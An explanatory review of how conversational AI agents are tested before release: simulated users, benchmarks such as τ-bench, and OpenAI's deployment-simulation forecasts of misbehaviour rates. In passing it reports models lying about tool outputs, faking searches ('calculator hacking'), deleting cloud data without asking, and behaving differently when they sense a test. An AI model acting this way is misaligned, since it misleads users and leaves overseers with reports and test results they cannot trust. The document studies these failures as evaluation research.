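# Simulated test scores and the decision to release a conversational AI agent: what they show and what other evidence is needed

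## How conversational agents are tested before release

A conversational agent is a language-model system that talks with users and can act for them through tools, such as a booking system or a customer database. Companies use these agents in customer support, sales and coaching, by text or voice. Tools set these agents apart from older chatbots. An agent that gets a returns rule wrong may send a mistaken refund as well as misinform the customer.

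A conversational agent combines a language model with a written policy on what the agent may do and when it must ask for confirmation, the tools it can use, and software that passes messages and tool calls between these parts. A change to any part can change how the agent behaves, so developers test the assembled agent and retest it after each change. Before release, they mostly use synthetic evaluation, which means testing on conversations written or generated for the test rather than taken from real users. Companies and public bodies often open an agent to customers because it scored well on such tests and passed a check by staff. People disagree about how much a good score can justify, and the answer depends a good deal on how the tests work.

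### What happens between building and opening

The evaluation harness is the software that runs an agent through test scenarios and scores the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, supplies most of the vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the harness usually runs several trials of the same task. It starts each trial from a clean copy of the data so that one trial can't affect the next.

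Testing a system that answers single questions is fairly simple, because testers only have to send a question and check the reply. Testing a conversational agent also requires someone to converse with it. In most test harnesses, this is a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the customer or patient.

When the conversation ends, a grader decides whether it succeeded. The grader may be a fixed rule, such as checking the database for a refund of the right amount, or another language model that compares the transcript with written criteria. People also grade conversations, often to check that the automatic graders are sound. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (the full record of the trial) from the outcome (the state of the system afterwards). The distinction matters for agents that take actions, because an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation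 exists. In the guide's sample task, a refund for a frustrated customer, rules check that the ticket is resolved, that a refund of no more than $100 was processed after an identity check, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

A conversational agent usually runs first in staging, a copy of the live system with test data and no real customers. Before it moves to production, the live system that customers use, it must meet at least one condition, called a release gate.

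*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox tested an assistant that answers questions from a company's own documents. Each time an engineer proposed a change, about 150 fixed queries ran automatically and returned results in under ten minutes. Larger and more varied sets then ran in staging, against stricter thresholds. Any answer without its sources blocked the change, and 95% of answers had to arrive within five seconds. Scores for tone and formatting appeared on a dashboard but did not block changes. The company's "production gate" scored a sample of live traffic, so it could trigger a rollback but could not protect the first customers who encountered a fault. The test material was part synthetic and part drawn from the logs of employees who were already using the assistant.

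In addition to running automatic tests, staff do manual QA before release, trying the agent or reading transcripts, usually in small numbers and from scripts. Kulkarni and colleagues write that engineers at Dropbox reviewed 5–10% of the regression suite (the tests that guard against old faults coming back) for each release. Anthropic considers reading transcripts very useful for finding out whether a grader works at all, but notes that it takes time, its coverage is uneven, and reviewers tire and disagree. Its guide also recommends building the first test set from 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A company whose agent has not yet been used by customers has few real failures to draw on, so it has to start from whatever its staff already check by hand.

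### One retail task from τ-bench

The best-known public test of this kind is τ-bench (short for "tool-agent-user"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built at Sierra, a company that develops and deploys customer-service agents. It has 50 tasks set at an airline and 115 at an online shop. The shop is a database of 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent accesses this database through 15 tools, seven of which can change a record.

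The agent has the shop's policy and the tools, but not the customer's instructions. The simulated user has those instructions and the conversation so far, but cannot see the agent's tool calls. Only the grader has the correct answer.

In one task the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who lives in zip code 80217. According to the hidden instructions, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should raise both requests together. If she can have only one of them, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know the saving either way. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Yao and colleagues print the ingredients of this task, from which a successful run would go roughly like this:

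1. Davis asks for the return and the exchange in one message.
2. The agent establishes who she is. In the revised version of the shop's policy that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, publish, it must find the account by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer supplies a user ID.
3. The agent looks up her order and the prices of the cheaper pet beds and chairs. These calls only read the database, and the grader ignores them.
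4. The policy now gets in the way. A customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A return changes the order's status to "return requested", and an exchange is possible only while the status is "delivered". The agent has to explain that she must choose, and tell her that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
5. Davis picks the return, because it saves more. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes.
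6. The agent calls the tool `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card that will receive the refund. The simulated user sends a stop signal, and the conversation is over.

The grader then makes two checks. It compares the final database with the one correct final database, and it searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". In the paper's notation

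r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. An agent that returned the bottle but never mentioned the $41.64 scores zero, the same as one that exchanged the chair by mistake. Wording, the order of the lookups and the length of the chat make no difference.

This mechanical check works only if the task has a single right ending, and the builders spent most of their manual effort ensuring that it did. They wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the result, removed any ambiguity and ran it again, eventually running more than 40 trials for each retail task. They warn that if an instruction does not state a payment method, the simulated user might choose a different one each time. The Davis instruction does not name one. Under the revised policy, a refund may go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, so her task has one right ending only if she has no gift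 card or never asks to use it.

An agent can also pass after breaking the policy. If it skipped the explicit yes in step 5, it would still leave the same database behind and pass. Yao and colleagues call a pass necessary but perhaps not sufficient for success. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions later audits that found faults in the tasks and the scoring.

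Later benchmarks have kept τ-bench's basic design, in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that uses tools. τ²-bench adds a telephone company whose customers have their own tools for operating a mock phone. The agent must talk them through steps such as switching off airplane mode or reseating a SIM card, and the grader then checks the state of the phone. Some customers have a persona, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who is confused by technical terms. All are instructed to reveal facts only when the agent asks for them, never invent any, carry out one action at a time, and stop once the goal is met. τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026, adds voice calls and searches through large collections of company documents, and corrects older tasks. *T1-Bench* (2026) applies the same basic design to a wider range of services.

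### From a score to a release

Suppose an agent passes 90% of its simulated tasks, staff spend an afternoon trying it and find nothing alarming, and the company opens it to customers. What the company wants to know is whether the agent will do an acceptable amount of harm. What it has measured is a test score. Getting from one to the other takes four steps:

```
test score
  → success with simulated users
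    → success with real people
      → success on live traffic
        → acceptable level of harm
```

The score measures success with simulated users only if the grader passes the conversations that went well and fails the others. Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on a task. The task must also be solvable from what the agent can see, and there must be enough trials that the score is not luck. τ-bench separately measures whether an agent passes the same task every time. Manual QA helps most with checking the grader, because a person who reads the transcript can notice that the agent made a change without the user's confirmation, which the database check overlooks.

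Success with simulated users predicts success with real people only if both groups lead the agent into the same mistakes about equally often. Simulated customers don't have to sound like real ones. If a simulated Davis is too polite, the estimate is still sound as long as politeness doesn't affect whether the agent returns the right item. But a real customer might cause mistakes that the simulation misses, for example by mentioning the exchange only after the return has gone through, when it is too late, or by giving a zip code from two addresses ago. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers often assume, without checking, that simulated users resemble real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) adds that the result may depend on which language model plays the customer, and that a simulation may fit some groups of people better than others. The calibration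 gap is the difference between an agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with real people on the same tasks. It can be positive or negative, since simulated customers may be easier or harder to serve than real ones. An average gap near zero can also hide large errors that cancel out. Staff who play the customer during manual QA are real people, but they know the product and often follow a script.

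Even a test with real people is some way from live traffic. Participants in a study typically act out an assigned task, with an invented order and no money of their own at stake. Live customers bring their own requests, in their own proportions, and the proportions alone can move the result. If requests of type k make up a share p_k of the traffic and the agent succeeds on a fraction s_k of them, its overall success rate is

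S = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

A hypothetical agent that handles 95% of returns correctly but only 60% of address changes would score 77.5% on a test set split evenly between the two. It would handle 91.5% of requests correctly if nine-tenths of real traffic were returns, but only 63.5% if nine-tenths were address changes. The test tasks therefore have to match the real mix, or the developer has to know the mix and reweight the results. Requests that nobody thought to include get no weight at all. The agent under test must also work roughly as the production agent does, which Anthropic calls essential, and the tools and data in staging must similarly match those in production. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently when it does, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

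The step from success on live traffic to an acceptable level of harm is of another sort, because a success rate counts every failure as equal. One agent may fail in 5% of conversations by handing the customer to a human colleague, and another in 5% by refunding the wrong card. They have the same score. A rough estimate of harm per conversation would be

H = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …,

where f_j is how often a failure of type j happens and c_j is how much damage it does, after allowing for whatever staff can catch and reverse. To use it, the company needs to know which failures occur as well as how many, and it needs enough conversations for the rare and expensive ones to turn up. It also has to settle what level it would accept, which no test can supply.

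People who accept that all four steps hold well enough for ordinary agents would base the release decision on simulated tests and manual review. Others would test the agent on real conversations, through either deployment simulation or shadow running. Deployment simulation gives a new model the openings of real past conversations and measures how it replies. In shadow running, the new agent processes live requests, but its replies and actions don't reach anyone. A third group would require use by real people before full release, either in a study or in a staged rollout, which opens the agent to a growing share of users and has set conditions for stopping.

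## The case for deciding on simulated tests and manual review

DoorDash, the food-delivery company, used to test changes to its support chatbot on a small share of live traffic, often 1%. Engineers read the transcripts to decide whether to release the new version more widely. Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, write that this worked while launches were infrequent. As the system grew, reading transcripts delayed every change, and unusual cases were hard to test on purpose. The company now tests changes on simulated customers first and treats the result as a "pre-production gate".

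DoorDash built its simulator for its own chatbots, but some of the firms that argue hardest for gating releases on simulated tests sell simulation tools. Rosenthal (2026), in *Experimenting in production is the new CX technical debt*, writes for LivePerson, which sells one named Syntrix. Rosenthal argues that fixing the software can't undo a failure in a live conversation, because the agent has already quoted the wrong policy to someone. Rosenthal also says that governance committees in regulated companies increasingly block deployments that lack "audit-ready proof" of testing, but the article doesn't name any such committee. Sierra's *Simulations* tells customers of the company's agent platform that they can gate releases on simulations "just like unit tests", and reports over 35,000 tests a day.

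### What simulated customers make possible

DoorDash collected 302 simulated conversations about order status in five minutes, while a test on 1% of live traffic took seven hours to produce 175. If the new version had mishandled one request in ten, DoorDash would have found out by mishandling about 17 real customers' requests.

A simulated test can also be repeated, so two versions of an agent can face the same customers with the same problems, whereas live customers differ from day to day. This makes it much easier to find out whether a change did damage, which people are bad at predicting from the change itself. Kulkarni and colleagues found that many faults at Dropbox came from edits to the prompt (the written instructions to the model) rather than from a change of model, and that altering one word could ruin the accuracy of citations.

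The remedy is to run regression tests, which repeat tasks the agent used to pass. Anthropic advises developers to keep these separate from capability tests, which measure what the agent can do. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, while regression tests should stay near 100%, so that any drop signals a fault. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, developers can add that task to the regression tests. Anthropic, which sells models, adds that teams with such tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them need weeks.

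Simulation can test situations that are too rare or too risky to wait for in production. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, list fraud, high-value refunds and extreme delays among the cases that DoorDash could not test before. The harness marks each simulated conversation, and a substitute service answers the agent's tool calls with prepared data. For a fraud case, that service reports a fraud flag on the account, and a grader checks that the agent refuses compensation. Gong and Bamba show one run in which a customer whose order never arrived asks for $18 back on the original payment method. The agent issues $18 in DoorDash credits instead, then admits the mistake and says it can't convert them into a refund, which would have left a real customer with only the credits.

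*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes similar uses at Meta, including simulations of spam, break-in attempts and unusually anxious customers. Sierra's *Voice Sims*, another product page, describes simulated phone calls with background noise and interruptions.

Simulation also leaves a record before any customer uses the agent, while a live trial produces logs only once customers are using it. DoorDash stores every conversation with its scores, and Dropbox logs the exact prompt and model behind each run. Rosenthal wants companies to show a governance committee which kinds of customer they tested, how often the agent failed in unusual cases, and whether it handed over to staff when policy required.

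Manual review adds judgement about tone and policy. At DoorDash, staff reading conversations from early launches noticed that the agent misread data fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. Engineers then wrote a grader for that one fault, compared its grades with human labels, and revised its instructions until the two agreed closely enough.

Luo and Gao measured how accurate people and graders are when they work together. A grader and a reviewer each judged whether the agent had completed the user's task in a conversation, and a stronger reviewer settled their disagreements. For one agent, the grader alone was right 75.6% of the time, reviewers alone 67.9%, and the combination 82.1%. For another, the grader and the reviewers were each right 75.0% of the time, and the combination 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for these differences, and even the combination got nearly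 one verdict in five wrong.

### How closely simulated customers have matched real ones

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine AI assistants, about half on maths tutoring and half on writing documents. Participants rated the assistants from 1 to 10. A language model then played the participants in new conversations, and a model also rated the assistants. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings across 27 groups, each pairing an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

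With plain instructions, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the person's traits, such as message length and feedback style. Without a profile, simulators were far too wordy. In tutoring they wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 24 with a profile and 16 for people. A tutoring conversation cost 9 cents with a simulator given a profile and $5.33 with a person.

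This is good evidence that simulators can rank assistants roughly as people do, and that improving the simulator is worthwhile. It is weaker support for using simulated scores to decide on a release. The researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then imitated, which a company without users can't do. Successive versions of an agent may also differ much less than the nine assistants did. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulator to rate 18 assistants on document writing, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction quality.

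In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Forty people each used it for two shopping tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400. For each person, the researchers then built a "digital twin", a language model prompted with that person's background, shopping habits and personality, and had it repeat the tasks. This produced 80 sessions with people and 80 with digital twins.

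The twins completed the tasks and sent about as many messages per session as people did (2.1 against 1.9). They also matched people on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. That match was easy to get because every participant bought something, so a twin that always bought would have agreed with all of them. Only 1.3% of the twin-person pairs chose the same product. Twins also clicked on more recommendations than people did and rated their satisfaction with the chosen product lower (3.97 out of 5 against 4.5).

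A defender of simulation can accept differences in product choice, since a test of Rufus doesn't require a twin to share a person's taste in monitors. A bigger problem is that the twins rarely reported frustration, whereas some participants were annoyed that Rufus had guessed their gender wrong. Sun and colleagues recommend twins for early testing and call their ratings "directional signals rather than definitive judgments".

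Comparisons between simulated and live conversations are more relevant to a release decision. In DoorDash's trial, 46% of simulated conversations ended in a request for a human or a transfer to one, compared with 44% of live ones. Given the trial's sample sizes, the true rates could still differ by about ten points, and the trial covered only one feature. An escalation rate also doesn't show whether the right customers reached a human.

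Warne and colleagues report a larger result. Their agent had trouble following raw logs, so they gave it a structured summary of what its tools had returned. Hallucinations (false statements by the agent) fell by 90% in simulation, and the improvement "carried over into production". They had tuned the agent on scenarios built from its own failures, so a fall in simulation was to be expected. The production result is therefore the one that matters, but they give no figure for it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) also reports gains in simulation and in live A/B tests, which split real customers at random between two versions. Customer satisfaction rose for all five deployed agents, in areas such as debt management and logistics.

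Online shops offer a more direct check because they record what real buyers did after a change. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026), from Shopify, compared simulated buyers with real ones after design changes to shops on a major e-commerce platform. It reports closer agreement than earlier methods achieved and a reduction in experiment time from weeks to under an hour. A later *SimGym* paper (2026) evaluates a simulation by whether it predicts the change in how often people add a product to the cart, and excludes shops where a promotion or price change could explain that change.

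The results depend heavily on the simulator. *UserArena* (2026) used 10,000 simulated users to repeat one real A/B test of two ways of ranking products. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real change in how often people clicked. Five others reproduced between 0.4% and 30% of it, and two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated it. The test measured shoppers' clicks rather than customers' conversations with an agent, but a company still can't know how accurate its simulator is without checking it against real outcomes.

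A team also cannot tell from the transcripts whether simulated customers are as hard to serve as real ones. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years in the service industry rated simulated complaints 4.12 out of 5 for realism. Plausible customers can still be too easy to serve, and Zhou and colleagues found that agents had higher success rates with most simulators than with real people.

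### How careful teams run the tests

The most useful scenarios come from past failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course on coding agents, tells the team responsible for a production incident to write a test for it and keep that test in the suite. DoorDash turns each support transcript it selects into one scenario, with the customer's story and temperament, so engineers can trace a failed test back to a real case. Dropbox adds low-scoring live answers to its tests, and Kulkarni and colleagues say these exposed faults that synthetic data often missed. A company building a new agent may have years of transcripts from human support staff to use instead.

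Luo and Gao insist on testing the simulated user before using it to judge an agent. The simulated user must raise every request in its instructions and add none, stay in character, write intelligibly, and give stable results when the agent hasn't changed. If it leaves out a request to exchange an item, for example, the agent gets credit for handling a request it never received.

It also makes sense to simulate the customer with several models. In *SimulatorArena*, GPT-4o agreed best with people on tutoring, and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed best on documents. If a new version of an agent does better with one simulator and worse with another, the result depends on the choice of simulator, and the developer should wait before drawing conclusions about the agent.

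The tests should cover both cases where the agent should act and cases where it should refuse. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided agents. For example, an agent that refunds everyone would pass a suite made up only of valid refund requests. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends changing one major thing at a time, rerunning the tests after every meaningful change, and comparing each run with a known baseline. Some teams also automate the release decision. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this using simulated users with five types of goal and five styles of pursuing it.

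### "No worse than before" and "safe to launch"

A flawed test can still compare two versions of an agent. Luo and Gao give the algebra for a flawed grader. Let p be the true share of conversations with a fault, TPR the share of faulty conversations that the grader flags, and FPR the share of sound ones that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is, on average,

y = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

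If a grader flags 80% of faulty conversations and 10% of sound ones, it can overstate the fault rates of two versions and still show which is worse. For example, if the old version has faults in 5% of conversations and the new one in 10%, the grader flags 13.5% of the old version's conversations and 17% of the new one's. Subtracting one figure from the other cancels most of the false alarms, but the resulting difference of 3.5 points is smaller than the true difference of 5.

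The same goes for simulated customers who are too easy to serve, as long as they raise both versions' scores equally, but they may not. If the new version has become worse at drawing out missing details, simulated customers who volunteer everything will hide the decline. Luo and Gao therefore call for measuring the grader's error rates again whenever the product, the model or the traffic changes.

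A claim that an agent is safe to launch gets no help from subtraction, because it concerns the level of failure itself. The claims that people rest on simulation differ a good deal in what they assume:

| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| The change broke nothing that used to work | The test's errors affect both versions alike |
| A known fault is gone | The scenario reproduces the conditions that caused it |
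| The agent is ready for a limited live trial | The tests cover the worst failures, and the trial can stop quickly |
| The agent is safe to launch | Simulated failure rates match real ones, the scenarios match real traffic, and the remaining harm is acceptable |

The "no worse" standard can't be applied to a first release, which has no earlier version to compare with, unless the company tests the system that the agent will replace. The standard also lets small losses add up. If each release may lose one point and still pass, ten releases can lose ten points, so the comparison should include a fixed baseline as well as the previous version.

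Companies that report on their own systems mostly use simulated or offline results to justify a limited trial, not a full release. DoorDash sends a change that passes simulation into an A/B test. GitHub's system for filtering false alarms about leaked passwords and keys cut those alarms by 95% on offline data. GitHub took this as grounds for "moving to online experimentation", not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

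The sellers make stronger claims. Sierra promises "launch ready" agents, and Rosenthal writes of "certifying readiness" before any customer is involved. But Rosenthal also concedes that an agent can pass a thousand scenarios and fail the next, because synthetic tests don't fully capture real customers, and that more of the same testing won't solve this.

The launch claim is easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm and staff can reverse them. Warne and colleagues set the required pass rate by what is at stake, perhaps 99.9% for some situations and lower for less serious ones. An agent that only reports where a parcel is can do little damage even if its real failure rate is twice the simulated one. The same underestimate could be expensive for an agent that can issue refunds.

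## The case for replaying real conversations through the new agent

Every scenario in a synthetic test was invented by a person or a language model. A company that already runs an agent can also draw test material from its logs, which record what customers actually asked and how often. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should test a new model on a random sample of those conversations.

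Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, make this case in most detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They argue that prompts chosen to provoke failures reveal little about how often a model will fail in ordinary use, though they still want stress tests for rare and severe failures. A random sample of real conversations has the right mix of requests, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it. Coverage then depends on how many conversations the developer replays and how well it can spot misbehaviour in the replies. Real conversations also contain fewer signs that the model is being tested.

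### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment simulation has five steps. Call the model now in use Y and its intended replacement X.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close to production as the developer can make it.
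3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts. The share of replies that show misbehaviour c, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate once X is live. The release decision can draw on these forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders run on X's real conversations. The developer checks whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast came.

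Williams and colleagues built this method for ChatGPT, but an online shop could follow the same steps. Suppose a customer once asked to return a water bottle and gave the shop's old agent a zip code that didn't match the account. The replay would stop at that message, and the new agent would write the reply. A grader would then check whether the new agent asked for other proof of identity or opened the account anyway. Replaying thousands of randomly chosen conversation openings would give an estimate of how often the new agent skips identity checks, and a month after release the shop could compare that estimate with its live logs. That comparison matters most for deciding how far to trust the method, because it builds a record of past forecasts and their errors.

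### How good the forecasts were

The researchers applied the method to four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies.

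They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One came from a test that OpenAI already used for launch decisions, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The difficult prompts cover nine of the content categories. Across three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Part of the gap comes from extremism, where the difficult prompts never produced a failure from any of the models. They therefore predicted no change each time, which was scored as wrong. Without extremism, deployment simulation got 9 of 10 right and the difficult prompts got 7 of 10. For changes smaller than 1.5 times, neither method did much better than chance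 (8 of 14 and 9 of 14). In its one miss among the large changes, deployment simulation predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce a third less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose by two-thirds.

The method also forecasts how often behaviours will occur. Across 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats an error by a factor of two the same for rare and common behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

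The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some of these behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common ones and the rare ones the right way round will correlate well. The published rates for GPT-5.4 allow a check. Across its 20 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and about 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Individual categories are more informative (rates per 100,000 replies):

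| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best in forecasting lying about tools. The real rate tripled, and a developer would have known about the increase before release. The method did poorly on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A developer who read the forecast of 1.7 would have thought the problem was nearly gone, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size "limit the reliance one can place on our pipeline".

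The researchers had also preregistered their tests, which means that they filed their predictions and the method of scoring them before seeing the results. Their main hypothesis was that deployment simulation would beat the previous model's rates. For a forecast p, and K misbehaving replies among N, the score was

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower the less surprising the outcome is under the forecast. Deployment simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.66. In other words, if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would favour deployment simulation at least this much about two times in three. The forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking did most of the damage to the average.

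The comparison with difficult prompts favoured deployment simulation (p = 0.047), but the researchers caution in the paper's appendix against treating that as confirmation. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already public but they had not yet looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and correcting them made deployment simulation look worse. The March forecasts provide the strictest test because they are the only ones finished before release. They showed no significant advantage over either the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

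Williams and colleagues attribute the main failure partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes the old rate hard to beat as a prediction. Deployment simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is a fair explanation, but before release nobody knows which rates will change. A large predicted change is a good reason to read the transcripts behind it, but a much weaker basis for estimating harm, because the pipeline sometimes produces large errors.

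The evidence for the audit step is more limited. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. But it was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in that period, and it was fairly common, so this result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch a rarer fault.

### Where the errors came from

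A forecast can miss because the test environment differs from production, or because people talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 had real conversations of its own and then replayed those through GPT-5.4 as well:

- r(5.4 → 5.4) against the real rate r(5.4) shows the error from the environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same.
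- r(5.4 → 5.2) against r(5.4 → 5.4) shows the error from using older conversations, since the model and the environment are the same.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The team suspects it generated the test replies with different software than it uses in production, and has since fixed this. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict how users will change.

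This result is encouraging only for modest updates, because the four models were successive versions of one product. If a shop's agent gains the power to issue refunds, customers will start asking it for refunds, and the old logs won't contain those requests. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as evidence about changes of that kind. They also suggest sampling the most recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates drift even when the model doesn't change.

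A developer can run part of this check before release by replaying the old model's conversations through the old model and seeing whether the replay reproduces the known rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 while preparing GPT-5.5, and the replay did not reliably reproduce them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes the method as "still experimental", with "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates.

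### Replaying an agent that changes records

Conversations with an agent that changes records are much harder to replay than ChatGPT conversations, which are mostly talk. If the Mei Davis task from τ-bench were a real conversation in a shop's logs, her order would have had the status "delivered" when she first wrote. After her return went through, the database would list the order as "return requested", and a new agent that looked it up would correctly refuse to return anything. The shop could play back the recorded tool results instead, but if the new agent tried an exchange, there would be no result to give it because the old agent never made that call. If the shop let the new agent act on the live database, the agent might refund a real customer twice.

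OpenAI's researchers got round this by having a second language model play the tools. They tested the idea on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, where one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated call gets its original result, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
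- a database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

A language model judge then saw the real and simulated continuations of a task side by side and had to pick the real one. The simulator fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A judge that could not tell the two apart would be fooled 50% of the time.

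This is a large improvement in plausibility, but plausible tool responses can still be wrong. A simulated payment system that returns "refund issued" looks real even if the actual system would have rejected the card. The judge and the simulator were both built on GPT-5.4, and the researchers tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge, though they strengthened the judge as they went. Replaying GPT-5.4's own coding tasks through GPT-5.4 gives better evidence. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehaviour in the replays were roughly within the error bars of the real rates.

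OpenAI has kept using the method for its coding agents. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Both models faced the same simulated tools, so many of the simulator's faults should affect them equally. But Astra's simulated runs fooled the judge only 42.6% of the time. Astra also mentioned more often than Sol in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which could account for some of its better behaviour. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The company treats the result as an additional signal about internal use, and says it doesn't directly measure how safe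 the model will be with outside customers.

Customer-service companies face the same obstacle. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), an account of testing customer-service agents before release, describes a simpler arrangement in which tools that only read, such as a knowledge-base search, may stay live, while tools that change records return invented responses in the right format. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. They could not show how the back-end systems would behave, how long they would take, or what lasting changes the agent would make. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the company's systems and keeping the two aligned. A shop may have an easier job than OpenAI if its database keeps a dated history of every order, because it could then restore the order to its state at the time of the conversation.

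### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors, and companies without logs, could replay conversations that others have collected. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to share them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of three newer models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

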